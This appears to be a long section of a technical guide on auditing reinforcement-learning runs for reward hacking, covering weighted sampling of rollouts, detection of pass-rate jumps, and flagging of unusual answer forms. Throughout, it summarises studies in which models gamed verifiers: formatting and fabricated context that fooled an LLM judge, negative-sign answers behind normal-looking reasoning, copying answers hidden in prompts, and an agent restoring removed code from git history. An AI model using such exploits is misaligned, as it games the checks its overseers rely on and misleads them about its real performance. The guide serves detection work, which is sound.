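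The same product appears in Egashira and colleagues' experiments with trigger words such as "python". Gupta and Joshi report that the loss of accuracy followed the trigger's advantage multiplied by its initial frequency. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026), the paper on the experiments, reports that overall error rates predicted the outcome poorly.

A rollout's advantage measures how strongly one update reinforces it, but the effect may not last. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) compared the probabilities of correct solutions to 800 problems before and after training, and found that GRPO almost never raised the probability of the least likely ones. Those solutions competed with more likely correct solutions to the same problem, but a rollout that is the only success in its group does not. An exploit such as an empty answer can also earn reward on many problems, so training can reinforce it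 repeatedly, unlike a one-off mistake.

### Sampling unequally and correcting for it

Auditors who read mostly lone successes will find more accepted errors, but the share they find will overstate q. They can correct for this if they know how likely each rollout was to enter the sample. The simplest way is to divide the rollouts into strata:

1. Sort the rewarded rollouts by the pass rate of their group. If reward has more than two levels, split them by reward as well.
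2. Decide how many rollouts to read from each stratum, and draw them at random within it.
3. Judge them in mixed order, without showing readers the stratum.
4. Weight each judged rollout by the size of its stratum divided by the number read from it.

The weight is the inverse of the probability of selection. A rollout with a 1 in 60 chance of selection stands for 60 rollouts, itself included. If N is the number of rewarded rollouts, Nₕ the number in stratum h, nₕ the number read there and kₕ the accepted errors found, the estimate is

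q = (1/N) Σ (Nₕ/nₕ) kₕ

Suppose a run produces 10,000 rewarded rollouts between two audits, in groups of eight, and auditors read 100 from each of three strata.

| Accepted rollouts in the group | Rewarded rollouts | Read | Accepted errors found | Weight | Estimated accepted errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | 500 | 100 | 20 | 5 | 100 |
| 3 to 6 | 3,500 | 100 | 2 | 35 | 70 |
| 7 or 8 | 6,000 | 100 | 1 | 60 | 60 |
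| Total | 10,000 | 300 | 23 | | 230 |

The unweighted share is 23 in 300, or 7.7%, but the weighted estimate of q is 2.3%. The unweighted share depends on how many rollouts auditors read from each stratum. If they next read 200 from the first stratum and 50 from each of the others, the share would rise to about 14% even if the policy had not changed.

The stratified audit is no less precise here than a random sample of 300, with a standard error of about 0.8 percentage points compared with 0.9. It also contains 23 accepted errors, while the random sample would contain only about seven, so readers have a much better chance of noticing a pattern. The estimate is least certain in the largest stratum, where a single error contributes 60 of the estimated 230. The exact interval for 1 error in 100 readings runs up to 5.4%, so that stratum alone could account for more than three percentage points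 of q.

If the only aim were to estimate q, auditors would read more rollouts from the large strata. *CleanScore* (2026), which describes audits of benchmarks, recommends assigning more items to strata that are large and vary a lot. It also recommends that any allocation based on variation use pilot data rather than the final results. In the example, the most precise split would be about 47, 114 and 139 readings. This would lower the standard error only slightly, to about 0.7 points, and auditors would find about 13 accepted errors instead of 23.

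A compromise is to read the same number of rollouts from each stratum, then add more where they are most useful. *Contamination at the Operating Point* (2026) did this when checking suspected overlaps between training and test images in face recognition. It inspected 10 cases from each of six strata, added 20 in each of the two where the most mistakes were expected, and reweighted the results by stratum size.

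Auditors can also skip the strata and draw each rollout with probability proportional to its advantage. The unweighted share of errors in such a sample estimates the fraction of all positive advantage that goes to accepted errors. Suppose the average advantages in the three strata are 2.2, 0.9 and 0.2, and accepted errors have the average advantage of their stratum. Accepted errors are then 2.3% of rewarded rollouts but receive about 5% of the positive advantage. The share of advantage is closer to what matters for training, while q is easier to compare between runs.

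Moya and colleagues point out that inverse-probability weighting gives an unbiased estimate only if every accepted rollout has some chance of selection. Very small chances also raise the variance, because a single sampled error with a 1 in 1,000 chance of selection would count as 1,000 errors. *Don't Match the Noise* (2026) therefore divides by the sum of the sampled weights instead of the known total, which lowers the variance but means the estimate is no longer exactly unbiased. In the three-stratum example, the sum equals the known total, so both methods give the same estimate.

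The weights also magnify readers' mistakes. A reader who mistakenly marks one correct rollout in the largest stratum as wrong adds 60 to the estimated number of accepted errors. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) gives a correction for stratified audits, but to use it, auditors need to know how often their readers reject correct rollouts and how often they accept incorrect ones.

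### Why some readings must stay random

Any choice of strata depends on a guess about where exploits occur, and training can make that guess wrong. In some of Li and colleagues' LeetCode runs, a caught hack received the same reward as any other failed solution. Hacking spread, and the share of hacks in groups where at least 12 of 16 rollouts passed rose from about half to more than 80%. The eight groups with the lowest pass rates then contained no more hacks than eight random groups.

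If the policy uses an exploit in all eight rollouts and the verifier accepts them all, each rollout has an advantage of zero. The same happens when the policy has learned to reproduce a wrong reference answer every time. A sample drawn in proportion to advantage will never include these rollouts, and reweighting the sample afterwards cannot correct for their absence.

Auditors can guard against both problems by reserving part of each audit, perhaps 50 to 100 readings, for a random draw from all rollouts. A rewarded rollout can then be picked in either the random draw or the targeted one, so its weight has to be the inverse of its probability of being picked in at least one of them.

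The random draw should include rejected rollouts because only they can reveal correct answers that were marked wrong. Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) ran the largest check of this kind in mathematics for *TinyV*. They generated four responses to each of more than 250,000 problems with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and collected about 226,000 that had a properly boxed answer but failed Prime Verifier, a widely used rule-based checker. About 87,000 of them, or 38.5%, were correct. Prime Verifier most often rejected correct answers because they contained ordinary language or differed from the reference answer in formatting or notation, such as using an interval in place of an inequality.

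Xu and colleagues used two language models, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct and Grok-3-mini-high, to label these responses, and counted a response as correct only if both models accepted it. They then read 200 of the accepted responses themselves and found one mistake. This check supports the 38.5% as a lower estimate, since it did not cover correct responses that one or both models had missed. The models also judged responses against the stored reference answers, although they found three of those answers to be wrong.

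The figure is a share of rejected responses, not of all model-generated responses as the abstract of *TinyV* says. Given roughly a million responses in total, the false-negative rate is lower, at about 10% or more. That is consistent with the 14% average that Huang and colleagues found for three rule-based verifiers.

Xu and colleagues also labelled rollouts during two GRPO runs and found that the checker wrongly rejected about 20% of them on average. They had selected problems with low measured pass rates, which may favour problems where the checker rejects correct answers, so the figure could be lower on an ordinary training set. The checker found no correct rollout for 50% of problems, compared with 35% for the language models.

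Errors on this scale distort the strata. If five of eight rollouts are correct but the checker recognises the answer format of only one, the log shows a lone success with an advantage of 2.65, and the other four correct rollouts each receive −0.38. A reader who examines a lone success should therefore also look at the final answers of the other seven rollouts.

Rejecting correct answers does more harm as the policy improves. *The Easy, the Hard, and the Learnable* (2026) describes how, as pass rates rise, successes lose almost all their advantage and the few remaining failures get strongly negative advantages. A single rejected rollout among eight has an advantage of −2.65. If its answer is correct, training suppresses that solution as strongly as it would reinforce a single success among eight.

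Reading a few rejected rollouts is enough to reveal a problem as common as the one in *TinyV*, where 38.5% of them were correct. A random sample of ten has a 99% chance of including at least one correct rollout. Wrong reference answers are harder to find if they affect only a small share of problems. Auditors can look for them in groups where the verifier rejected every rollout but most rollouts gave the same answer. Every rollout in such a group has zero advantage. The shared answer may be a common mistake, or it may be correct and the reference wrong.

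## Choosing rollouts by sudden jumps in a problem's pass rate

Reward and advantage describe a single training step. If a run repeats problems, auditors can also compare a problem's pass rate with its earlier ones and read the rollouts where it suddenly rises. The policy may have learned to solve the problem, or it may have found an answer that the verifier wrongly accepts. Jumps can also point to groups that sampling by advantage misses. If a problem goes from none of its eight rollouts passing to all eight passing, every rollout has zero advantage at both visits.

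### The trigger step by step

1. At every visit to a problem, store the training step, the number of rollouts, the number rewarded and the text of the rollouts.
2. Compare the newest count with those from recent visits, perhaps the last five. Older counts describe a weaker policy.
3. Rank the problems by how improbable the newest count would be if the pass rate had not changed.
4. For the problems at the top, read two or three rewarded rollouts from the newest visit and any rewarded ones from before the jump. If none earned reward before, read a few rollouts with the most common rejected answer.

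If the rollouts after the jump contain a step that the earlier ones lacked, the policy has probably learned something. If the steps are the same and only the last line differs, the auditor should solve the problem independently before trusting the reference answer.

A binomial test supplies the probability for the ranking. If a problem's past pass rate is p, the chance of x or more successes in n rollouts is

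P(X ≥ x) = Σ C(n, j) pʲ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʲ, summed from j = x to j = n

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j rollouts from n. At a pass rate of 10%, five or more successes in eight have a probability of about 0.043%.

### How many alarms are false

If all 10,000 problems in a training set had a steady pass rate of 10%, an alarm set at five successes would go off by chance about four times per epoch. The number of false alarms depends heavily on the pass rate.

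| Steady pass rate | Chance of five or more successes in eight | False alarms per 10,000 problems |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.0015% | 0.15 |
| 10% | 0.043% | 4.3 |
| 20% | 1.0% | 104 |
| 30% | 5.8% | 580 |

Auditors should therefore rank by probability instead of using the same count for every problem.

The test also treats the past pass rate as known, although auditors only have an estimate. Suppose the policy solved a problem in 4 of 40 earlier rollouts and then in 5 of 8. Fisher's exact test allows for the uncertainty in both counts by taking the nine successes in 48 rollouts as given and calculating how often five or more would fall among the last eight by chance. The probability is 0.32%, about seven times the binomial figure. The estimate is even less certain with only one earlier visit. With eight rollouts per visit, a problem with a steady pass rate of about 40% goes from at most one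 success to at least five in nearly 2% of pairs of visits.

Ordinary learning causes many more alarms than chance does. In *What Outcome RL Buys*, Yang (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on physics problems. When the policy had solved a problem in one to six of eight attempts, its solve rate at the next visit was 16 to 18 percentage points higher. If a problem's pass rate rises from 10% to 27%, the chance of five or more successes in eight attempts is 3.8%, or about 380 alarms per 10,000 such problems. Gains can also be much slower. On 60 hard problems that training revisited often, successes rose from 7.0 to 15.4 per 64 rollouts over 11 visits.

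Auditors can allow for normal progress by comparing each problem with others that had similar pass rates in the past. If problems that used to pass 10% of the time now pass 27% of the time on average, five successes in eight are unremarkable, but seven or more have a probability of 0.06%. This comparison misses an exploit that raises the pass rates of all the problems together, so auditors also need to compare each problem with its own past.

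A problem's first success is a poor trigger for an audit. In *What Drives the Zero-to-One Jump?*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on a fixed set of 1,024 mathematics problems and counted a problem as solved if at least one of 64 rollouts succeeded. In one set of runs, an average of 120 problems went from unsolved to solved, and 116 went from solved to unsolved. Sampling alone can produce much of this change. A problem with a steady pass rate of 1% has a 47% chance of at least one success in 64 rollouts, so if it is measured twice, it has about a 25% chance of appearing newly solved the second time.

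### A running sum for problems visited often

A pass rate that rises over several visits may never produce one striking count. The cumulative sum, or CUSUM, a method that the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954, adds up smaller excesses. After each visit, auditors update a score W that starts at zero:

W = max(0, W + x − k)

Here x is the number of rewarded rollouts at the visit and k is an allowance for normal variation. An alarm goes off when W reaches a threshold h. In groups of eight, a pass rate of 10% gives 0.8 successes on average and a pass rate of 40% gives 3.2. Auditors who want to detect a rise from 10% to 40% could set k at the midpoint, 2, and h at 4.

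Suppose five visits give 1, 0, 3, 4 and 3 successes. The score is then 0, 0, 1, 3 and 4, and the alarm goes off at the fifth visit although no single count reached five. The score also helps date the change. *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes* (2026), which uses CUSUM to find hostile text in prompts, describes the standard rule, which places the change at the last reset to zero. Auditors in this example would therefore compare rollouts from the first two visits with those from the last three.

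With these settings, a problem with a steady pass rate of 10% triggers a false alarm about once in 8,900 visits, or roughly one false alarm each time training goes through 10,000 such problems. If the rate rises to 40%, the alarm triggers after 3.7 visits on average. Waiting for five or more correct rollouts in a single visit would take 5.8 visits on average and cause about four times as many false alarms.

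Visiting a problem several times can still take many steps. A run that uses 100 problems per step returns to each of 10,000 problems only every 100 steps, and the exploit of submitting empty answers took over within about 170 steps. Some runs end before any problem has come up twice. Engineers can avoid the long wait between visits by setting aside a fixed panel of perhaps 200 problems and sampling eight rollouts for each every 20 steps. The panel takes extra computation, but nobody has to read the rollouts until a jump in pass rate triggers an alarm.

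An alarm should lead someone to read the rollouts, not trigger an automatic penalty. *Online Change-point Detection for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly separates detecting a change from deciding how to respond. A penalty based on jumps alone would also apply to problems that the policy had just learned to solve, because Moya and colleagues proved that there is no guarantee of distinguishing these from exploits using the training log.

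### Jumps on one problem and on many

A jump on one problem usually has an explanation specific to that problem, such as chance, a newly learned solution or a wrong reference answer that the policy has started to match. Reading the problem carefully can show which explanation is right.

Chance is a much less likely explanation when several unrelated problems jump in the same step. If a step contains 100 problems with a steady pass rate of 10%, three or more will reach five successes by chance about once in 80,000 steps. The jumps probably share a cause, and auditors can look for it by reading one rollout from each of many problems instead of several from one.

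A sudden jump in pass rate may have a harmless cause. In Yang's physics run, the score on held-out hard problems rose from 0.16 to 0.26, almost entirely because the policy learned to finish within the token limit. The share of solutions it finished rose from 39% to 69%, while accuracy among finished solutions stayed at 38%. Engineers can check for this by comparing how many rollouts hit the limit before and after the jump.

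In another run, Yang added a reward for describing the physical set-up correctly. The policy learned to append the units that the answer matcher required, which produced an apparent gain of 99% without any real improvement. Appending units works on many problems regardless of their physics.

### A jump from 5% to 95%

*When the Judge Gets Played* (Su, 2026) describes a sudden rise in scores that turned out to come from an exploit. The task was question answering with a model judge, not mathematics, and the scores were for whole benchmarks rather than individual problems.

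Su trained four language models with four mixtures of rewards, 16 runs in all, to improve how models decline unanswerable questions. In one run, Su trained Qwen3-4B only on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts. GPT-4o set the reward by comparing each response with the reference answer. It also scored the model on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions that Su did not use for training.

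The SimpleQA score stayed near 5% for about 400 steps. Over the next few hundred steps, it rose to about 95%, and the HotpotQA score rose from about 30% to the same level. None of the other 15 runs behaved this way.

Su first checked whether each response contained the reference answer or its significant words. The post's table for the end of training gives these figures for 150 SimpleQA questions:

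| Run | Contains the reference answer | Judged correct | Judged correct without the reference answer, as a share of those judged correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B before training | 8.0% | 5.3% | 12% |
| Qwen3-4B, HotpotQA only | 6.7% | 31.3% | 85% |
| Qwen3-4B, mixed rewards | 10.0% | 4.7% | 29% |
| Qwen3-8B, HotpotQA only | 4.0% | 4.0% | 33% |

The table puts the exploiting run at 31.3%, not 95%. Su calls the table a "cleaner snapshot" but does not explain the difference, so the size of the final effect is uncertain. Even at 31.3%, GPT-4o accepted 47 responses, about 40 of which lacked the reference answer. (The post's summary says that only 6.7% of the accepted responses contained it, but 6.7% is the share of all responses. Among accepted ones, it was about 15%.)

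Word matching rejects correct paraphrases and accepts responses that mention the right answer before choosing another. The 29% and 33% in the last column each come from only two responses. But these weaknesses can't easily explain 40 mismatches in one run, especially since the policy's responses contained the reference answer slightly less often after training than before.

GPT-4o's errors were also consistent enough for training to reinforce them. When Su had it grade the same responses five times, the SimpleQA score stayed between 32% and 34%, and at least 95% of responses received the same grade every time.

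Su then read the outputs by hand. The policy had started using headings, bold text, bullet points and sections labelled "Key context:", some of which were fabricated. On HotpotQA, 59% of its responses contained third-level headings, compared with at most 22% in any other run, and 55% contained a fabricated context section, compared with at most 13% in the others.

To test whether the format caused the higher scores, Su asked GPT-4o to reformat responses from several models without changing their answers, then judged them again. The untrained model's SimpleQA score rose from 5.3% to 17.3%, and to 20.0% when a GPT-5 model did the reformatting. Format therefore seems to raise the score by 12 to 15 points. Some of that rise could come from the reformatting models correcting answers, because Su does not report whether the reformatted responses contained the reference answer more often.

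GPT-4o's reformatting raised the exploiting policy's score on SimpleQA by 10 points, almost as much as it raised the other models' scores, although Su writes in the post that the policy's score "barely moves". On HotpotQA, the policy's score fell by 4 points. When GPT-5 did the reformatting, the score fell by 1.3 and 5.3 points on the two benchmarks. Format alone also doesn't explain the gap between the untrained model's 17 to 20% after reformatting and the trained policy's 31.3%. The fabricated context may explain some of that gap.

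Su replaced the long judging prompt with a five-line one that has the judge check only whether two answers are equivalent, and has not seen the exploit since, across many runs. Only one of the original 16 runs developed the exploit, and at that rate it would take about 47 more runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it again. The new judge also used a lower sampling temperature, which may have contributed to any improvement.

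A trigger on individual problems' pass rates would probably have caught this exploit if training had revisited the problems. The chance of seven or more successes in eight attempts is 0.13% at a pass rate of 30% and 94% at a pass rate of 95%.

### Errors among newly rewarded answers

Auditors can also look at everything that has started to earn reward since the last checkpoint and measure how much of it is wrong. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) did this for medical and scientific questions in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. Their verifier was a language model that marked each response against a list of criteria. Every 25 training iterations, they took the criteria that had changed from unmet to met and calculated the weighted share that three stronger models all rejected.

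With GPT-4o-mini as the verifier, that share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on scientific ones. With the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 21% on medical questions and between 19% and 28% on scientific ones. These percentages are weak evidence about mathematics runs, because the three models are not human readers and a marking criterion is not a final answer in mathematics.

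The method is easy to apply to a fixed panel of mathematics problems. Suppose the verifier accepts 400 answers at both checkpoints, of which 1% are wrong, and another 50 only at the later checkpoint, of which 30% are wrong. Overall, 4.2% of accepted answers are wrong, so an auditor who reads ten at random has a 35% chance of finding an error. Reading ten of the newly accepted answers instead raises that chance to 97%.

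Some newly accepted answers will be wrong even without an exploit. A wrong answer that the verifier accepts only occasionally counts as newly accepted each time it passes after a rejection. Auditors should therefore give more weight to growth in the error rate than to its level at the first checkpoint.

### Predicting which problems spread an exploit

Some problems may deserve attention before their pass rates jump. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) describes a simulator built from coding runs in which policies could exploit weak tests. For each problem, the simulator tracks the probabilities of a correct solution, a hack and anything else. It also estimates how much reinforcing a hack on one problem increases hacking on the others, and ranks the problems by that effect.

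One of the top-ranked examples returned stored outputs for three inputs and zero for all others. In that coding task, ordinary wrong programs that happened to pass the visible tests were much more common than such hard-coding, but hard-coding eventually dominated training. An exploit therefore doesn't always spread from the problems with the most accepted errors.

Deng and colleagues fitted their simulator to ten runs of a small model, then used it to predict when hacks would reach half of all rollouts in runs of a larger one. The median error was 11.3%. The initial hacking rate alone did not determine the timing, and generating more rollouts per problem could make hacks reach that level sooner. Engineers could use the simulator to rank problems and choose a fixed panel from them, but it needs earlier runs with labelled hacks, and Deng and colleagues did not test it on mathematics.

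### Genuine learning can also jump

A policy that improves gradually can appear to learn a problem all at once. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) gives the example of a problem with five steps. If the policy completes each step 30% of the time, it solves the whole problem 0.24% of the time (0.3⁵). At 70% per step, it solves the problem 16.8% of the time. In a group of eight rollouts, the chance of at least one success rises from about 2% to 77%.

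Larger jumps occur in code. In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on programming puzzles that it had failed in all 128 attempts. After a warm-up that gave partial credit, they rewarded only complete solutions. The policy solved fewer than 1% for about 450 steps, then jumped to nearly 100%. Memorised answers are an unlikely explanation, because the tests ran each program and the policy also solved held-out puzzles. The curve looks much like the one in Su's exploiting run.

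A jump on many problems at once can also be genuine. When Sun and colleagues trained a policy to write simulations of bouncing balls, its success rate across a mixture of six problem families jumped to 70% near step 200. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) suggests that similar jumps across problems in an artificial task may occur because successes on different problems all strengthen the same mechanism until it works everywhere. This explanation is tentative because the researchers did not examine the models' internals.

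In mathematics, *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) found that training enabled the policy to solve some problems that the original model had failed in 256 attempts, but that the policy later lost the ability to solve some of them. A gain that disappears is therefore not good evidence of an exploit. Zhu and colleagues found that failed rollouts had more uncertain openings on problems that the policy was about to solve. But they used the verifier to determine which problems were solved, so this uncertainty cannot separate real solutions from errors that the verifier accepted either.

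A second checker helps auditors decide which jumps to read first. In Su's run, the judge's score rose while the word-matching score did not, and that gap was a much stronger warning than the jump itself. No such gap appears if both checkers use the same wrong reference answer.

### Errors that never jump

Looking for jumps can miss an error that the verifier rewards from the first step, because there is no earlier, lower pass rate to compare with. If the initial policy already answers 10,000 to the counting problem with the wrong reference answer, the verifier may reward seven of eight rollouts every time the problem comes up. False positives from some leaky code tests also stayed level throughout training.

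The trigger also misses cases where the policy replaces correct answers with wrong ones that the checker accepts. If the checker accepts both 10,000 and 10,001, the policy could switch from the correct answer to the wrong one while the pass rate stays at six in eight.

An exploit that slightly raises the pass rate on many problems is also hard to detect. If it raises every pass rate from 50% to 55%, the average problem gains 0.4 successes in eight rollouts, far too little to trigger an alarm. Pooling 1,000 problems makes the rise obvious, at about nine standard errors, but ordinary learning could produce the same rise.

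To find errors that were there from the start, auditors can read a random sample of the initial policy's rewarded rollouts. They can add rollouts from problems that a weak policy solves surprisingly often, such as a competition problem with eight successes at its first visit. They still need to read random samples during the run to find errors that enter later without changing the pass rate.

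## Choosing rollouts by new or unusual forms of answer

An exploit that slightly raises the pass rates of many problems will not trigger an alarm on any single problem. But if it depends on writing the answer in a particular form, that form becomes more common across the whole run. Auditors can look for this by recording the form of each final answer, regardless of its value, and then reading rollouts whose form the model rarely produced before training.

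### Reducing an answer to a form

Many mathematics prompts tell the model to put its final answer in a box, using a LaTeX command, and the verifier extracts whatever is inside. A short program can describe each answer by five features:

- type, such as integer, decimal, fraction, algebraic expression, set, interval, sentence or nothing at all
- length, in bands such as 1 to 5, 6 to 20 and more than 20 characters
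- number of boxed expressions in the rollout
- characters used, such as digits, letters, a minus sign or a non-Latin script
- whether the type matches that of the reference answer

Suppose the reference answer is 3/4 and a rollout ends with 0.75 in a box. The form of this answer is a single boxed decimal of 1 to 5 characters, written with digits and a point, whose type differs from the reference's. The wrong answer 0.80 has the same form. Because the form doesn't depend on the value, one exploit can produce the same form on thousands of unrelated problems.

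The form of an answer also depends on the problem. A batch with more geometry problems will contain more square roots, even if the policy has not changed. Auditors should therefore compare checkpoints on the same problems, such as a fixed panel.

### Scoring and reading new forms

Before training starts, engineers sample rollouts from the initial model and count the forms among those that earn reward. If c of N rewarded rollouts have a given form, its rarity score is

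s = −log₁₀((c + 1) / (N + 1))

A score of 2 means about one rewarded rollout in 100 had this form before training, and a score of 3 means about one in 1,000. Adding 1 keeps the score finite for forms that never appeared. The count excludes rejected rollouts because an untrained model may often fail to finish and give no answer. If a model judge later starts to reward missing answers, that form should count as new.

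The table gives invented counts for 5,000 rewarded rollouts at each of two checkpoints.

| Form of the final answer | Type of reference | Before training | Step 200 | Rarity score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integer, one box | Integer | 3,100 | 3,020 | 0.2 |
| Fraction, one box | Fraction | 1,000 | 960 | 0.7 |
| Expression, one box | Expression | 780 | 735 | 0.8 |
| Decimal, one box | Fraction | 110 | 65 | 1.7 |
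| Integers in two or more boxes | Integer | 9 | 140 | 2.7 |
| Integer with a comma between thousands, one box | Integer | 1 | 80 | 3.4 |

Auditors would read perhaps five rollouts from each of the last two rows. Suppose they find that the answers with commas are correct, and the policy has only started to write 12,500 instead of 12500. Suppose they also find that some rollouts with several boxes have a wrong answer in the last box, but were rewarded because the verifier accepts a match in any box and an earlier one matches the reference. If half of the 140 rollouts with several boxes have this error, a random five of them have a 97% chance of including at least one that does. A random sample of all rewarded rollouts would need about 213 rollouts to have a 95% chance of including one.

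Five features allow hundreds of combinations, most of them rare. A form that makes up one in 5,000 rewarded rollouts has a 37% chance of being absent from a baseline of 5,000 rollouts, so harmless forms will keep appearing as new. Auditors can merge forms that differ in only one feature, such as two boxes and three boxes, and skip groups with fewer than about five rollouts, or 0.1% of the total.

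### Which kinds of answer verifiers get wrong

A rule-based verifier uses features of the text to extract and compare answers, so a faulty rule tends to fail on every answer with the feature it relies on.

Ray (2026), in *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, studied this by fuzzing, which tests software with large numbers of deliberately awkward inputs. Ray wrote a mathematics verifier with typical bugs and a stricter one without them, then ran both on the same generated completions. In each of ten repetitions, 120 of the 200 completions were wrong. The buggy verifier accepted an average of 83% of the wrong completions, and the strict one accepted none. Because Ray designed the inputs to trigger the bugs, the 83% is not an estimate of the error rate of a verifier in use.

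The more useful result is which inputs separated the two verifiers. Ray started from a verifier that took the first number anywhere in the text as the answer, and added one check at a time:

1. With no checks, it accepted 100 of 120 wrong completions.
2. When it required an explicit marker for the final answer, it accepted 28.
3. A check for contradictory final answers left the number at 28.
4. Stricter reading of numbers, with a tight tolerance, brought it to zero.

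Auditors who count the forms of answers can spot a missing marker or a second final answer, but not a slightly wrong number, because it leaves the form unchanged.

Ray also ran 100 of the completions through math-verify, a widely used open-source checker. It accepted 10 of the 60 that Ray had labelled wrong, and in all 10 the reference value appeared in the prose without a proper final answer. Whether these are errors depends on the task's rules, and Ray describes them as a mismatch with a stricter standard. A second checker, built on SymPy, accepted none of the 60. Both checkers accepted all 40 correct completions, so the SymPy checker rejected no correct answers in this test, although Ray presents its lower acceptance rate as a drawback of strictness. It could still reject correct answers in formats that Ray did not include.

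A simple optimiser can find such bugs from reward alone. Ray gave each completion template in a fixed pool an adjustable score and raised the scores of templates that earned reward from the buggy verifier. Mean reward reached 0.97, while the strict verifier accepted only 17% of the same output. The pool contained exploits from the start and the experiment used no language model, so it does not measure how soon a policy would discover an exploit.

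Xin's audit covers the opposite error, the rejection of correct answers. Xin applied 43 kinds of rewrite to 4,990 reference answers and collected 307,420 verdicts from four checkers. Acceptance ranged from 53.8% to 95.2% on rewrites that kept the meaning and fell within the checker's stated scope. The table gives rejection rates for three of the checkers. An asterisk marks kinds of answer outside a checker's stated scope.

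| Kind of rewrite | math-verify, LaTeX setting | math-verify, plain setting | String normaliser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spaces, line breaks and punctuation | 37.2% | 50.0% | 4.4% |
| Sets and intervals | 37.5% | 97.5%* | 100%* |
| Unreduced fractions | 0.0% | 100%* | 100%* |
| Square roots | 0.2% | 31.4%* | 35.1% |

The fourth checker returned no verdict on any sets or unreduced fractions. A training run that treats a crash as a failure would reject all of these answers.

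Xin reports that the two settings of math-verify disagree on 49.9% of pairs. According to the published counts, nearly half of those disagreements involve kinds of answer that the plain setting is not meant to handle. The figure is therefore a poor measure of faults in the software, but an engineer who picks the wrong setting would still lose the rewards for those answers. Xin generated the rewrites by program, and a policy will write them in different proportions, so a checker's overall rejection rate in training could be much higher or lower.

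Auditors can also choose rejected rollouts by the form of their answers. If the verifier rejects almost every answer of one form across many problems, reading a few will show whether the answers are wrong or the verifier can't parse them. When a reader finds a suspicious form among rewarded rollouts, an engineer can write wrong answers to other problems in that form and submit them to the verifier. If it accepts them, the exploit does not depend on the original problem.

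### Plain text checks and the model's internals

A small experiment with Qwen2.5-0.5B suggests that elaborate detectors may add little when the text already shows the exploit. The experimenter trained the model with GRPO on synthetic arithmetic, using a checker that also accepted the result of treating every minus sign as a plus. The model never found this bug unaided. The experimenter then lengthened the expressions to eight terms, printed the wrong value in the prompt as a hint and added an example that copied it. Within about five training steps, the share of exploiting rollouts rose from zero to 100% and true accuracy fell from 64% to zero.

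The experimenter next trained linear probes, simple classifiers that take a model's internal activations as input. The best probe separated exploiting rollouts from honest ones with an AUC of 0.998, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Comparing the answer with the hint in the prompt identified every exploiting rollout, and the size of the answer alone gave an AUC of 0.98.

Only someone who knows about the bug would write a check that makes the comparison with the hint. An auditor who didn't know about it could still have noticed the exploit, because the rollouts contained an answer and no working. But the final answers were ordinary integers, so the auditor would have needed the length of the whole rollout as a sixth feature. When the experimenter required several lines of working, the model did not learn to fake them, and accuracy rose from 78% to 91%. These results come from single runs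 of one very small model.

Larger models have learned exploits in which the working looks normal. In *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025) trained models on mathematics problems with a verifier that accepted the correct answer or any negative number. The models learned to reason as usual and put a minus sign in front of the result. One rollout reached 115,200 in its working and answered −115,200. A 72-billion-parameter language model that read the reasoning for signs of cheating did poorly on these rollouts, because the reasoning contained almost nothing suspicious. The exploit does change the form of the answer, so where few reference answers are negative, a count of negative answers would make it obvious.

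In a second experiment, they hid the correct answer in the prompt as a problem number, and the policy learned to copy it. The copied answers are correct and look ordinary, so an auditor can't find them by looking for accepted errors or unusual forms. Wang, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints*, instead group such rollouts by their effect on the model. They calculate how training on each rollout would change a small set of added parameters, compress the result into a short vector and sort the vectors into two clusters. An expert then labels each cluster after reading the 16 rollouts nearest its centre, 32 in all.

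On logic and coding tasks, the method's F1 score, which accounts for both missed hacks and false alarms, was about 80%. On mathematics tasks, it detected copying from the earliest checkpoints onward, but it became less accurate once more than 90% of rollouts were hacks. Language models acted as the expert, so the experiment does not show whether people could label the clusters from 16 examples. The method also assumes that the rollouts are of two kinds, and auditors of an ordinary run do not know in advance whether they are.

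### Tools that group rollouts for human readers

Hodoscope, an open-source tool, groups the actions of coding agents roughly as a table of forms groups answers (Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan, 2026, *Hodoscope*). A language model summarises each action without details such as file names, and a second model turns the summary into a vector. The tool plots the vectors on a plane so that similar actions lie close together, then colours each region by how much denser one group of runs is there than the average of the others. A person clicks on points in the densest regions and reads the actions behind them. *Hodoscope visualization for efficient human supervision* explains that the verdict is left to a person because language-model monitors often accepted an agent's excuse for cheating.

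Zhong and colleagues found a flaw in Commit0, a benchmark in which agents rewrite code removed from a software library. One cluster consisted of commands that browse the project's history, and it was much denser for MiniMax-M2.5 than for other models. The history still contained the removed code, and the agent copied it back. After the benchmark's maintainers erased the history and tested the models again, MiniMax-M2.5's score fell from 50.0% to 18.8%, and four other models lost about 12.5 points each.

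The second test is strong evidence for MiniMax-M2.5, which also took almost four times as long once it could no longer copy. The evidence is weaker for some of the other models. Every published score is a multiple of one sixteenth, which suggests that the test had only 16 tasks. If so, MiniMax-M2.5 went from solving eight tasks to solving three, while each of the other four models solved two fewer, and repeated runs of the same model could differ by that much.

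Zhong and colleagues measured the labour saved by counting how many actions a reviewer would read before reaching the first confirmed exploit. In Hodoscope's order, the reviewer would read at most about four on each of three benchmarks, compared with 6, 29 and 91 in random order. The researchers confirmed exploits using fixed rules for kinds they already knew about, so the figures measure how quickly reviewers would reach a known kind of exploit. The test does not measure the time reviewers spend on harmless clusters in a run with no exploit.

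In a mathematics run, auditors would naturally compare rollouts from before training with rollouts from the current policy. Zhong and colleagues warn that the method loses much of its advantage when misbehavior is equally common in all groups, and that an exploit found in very few runs may not form a visible cluster.

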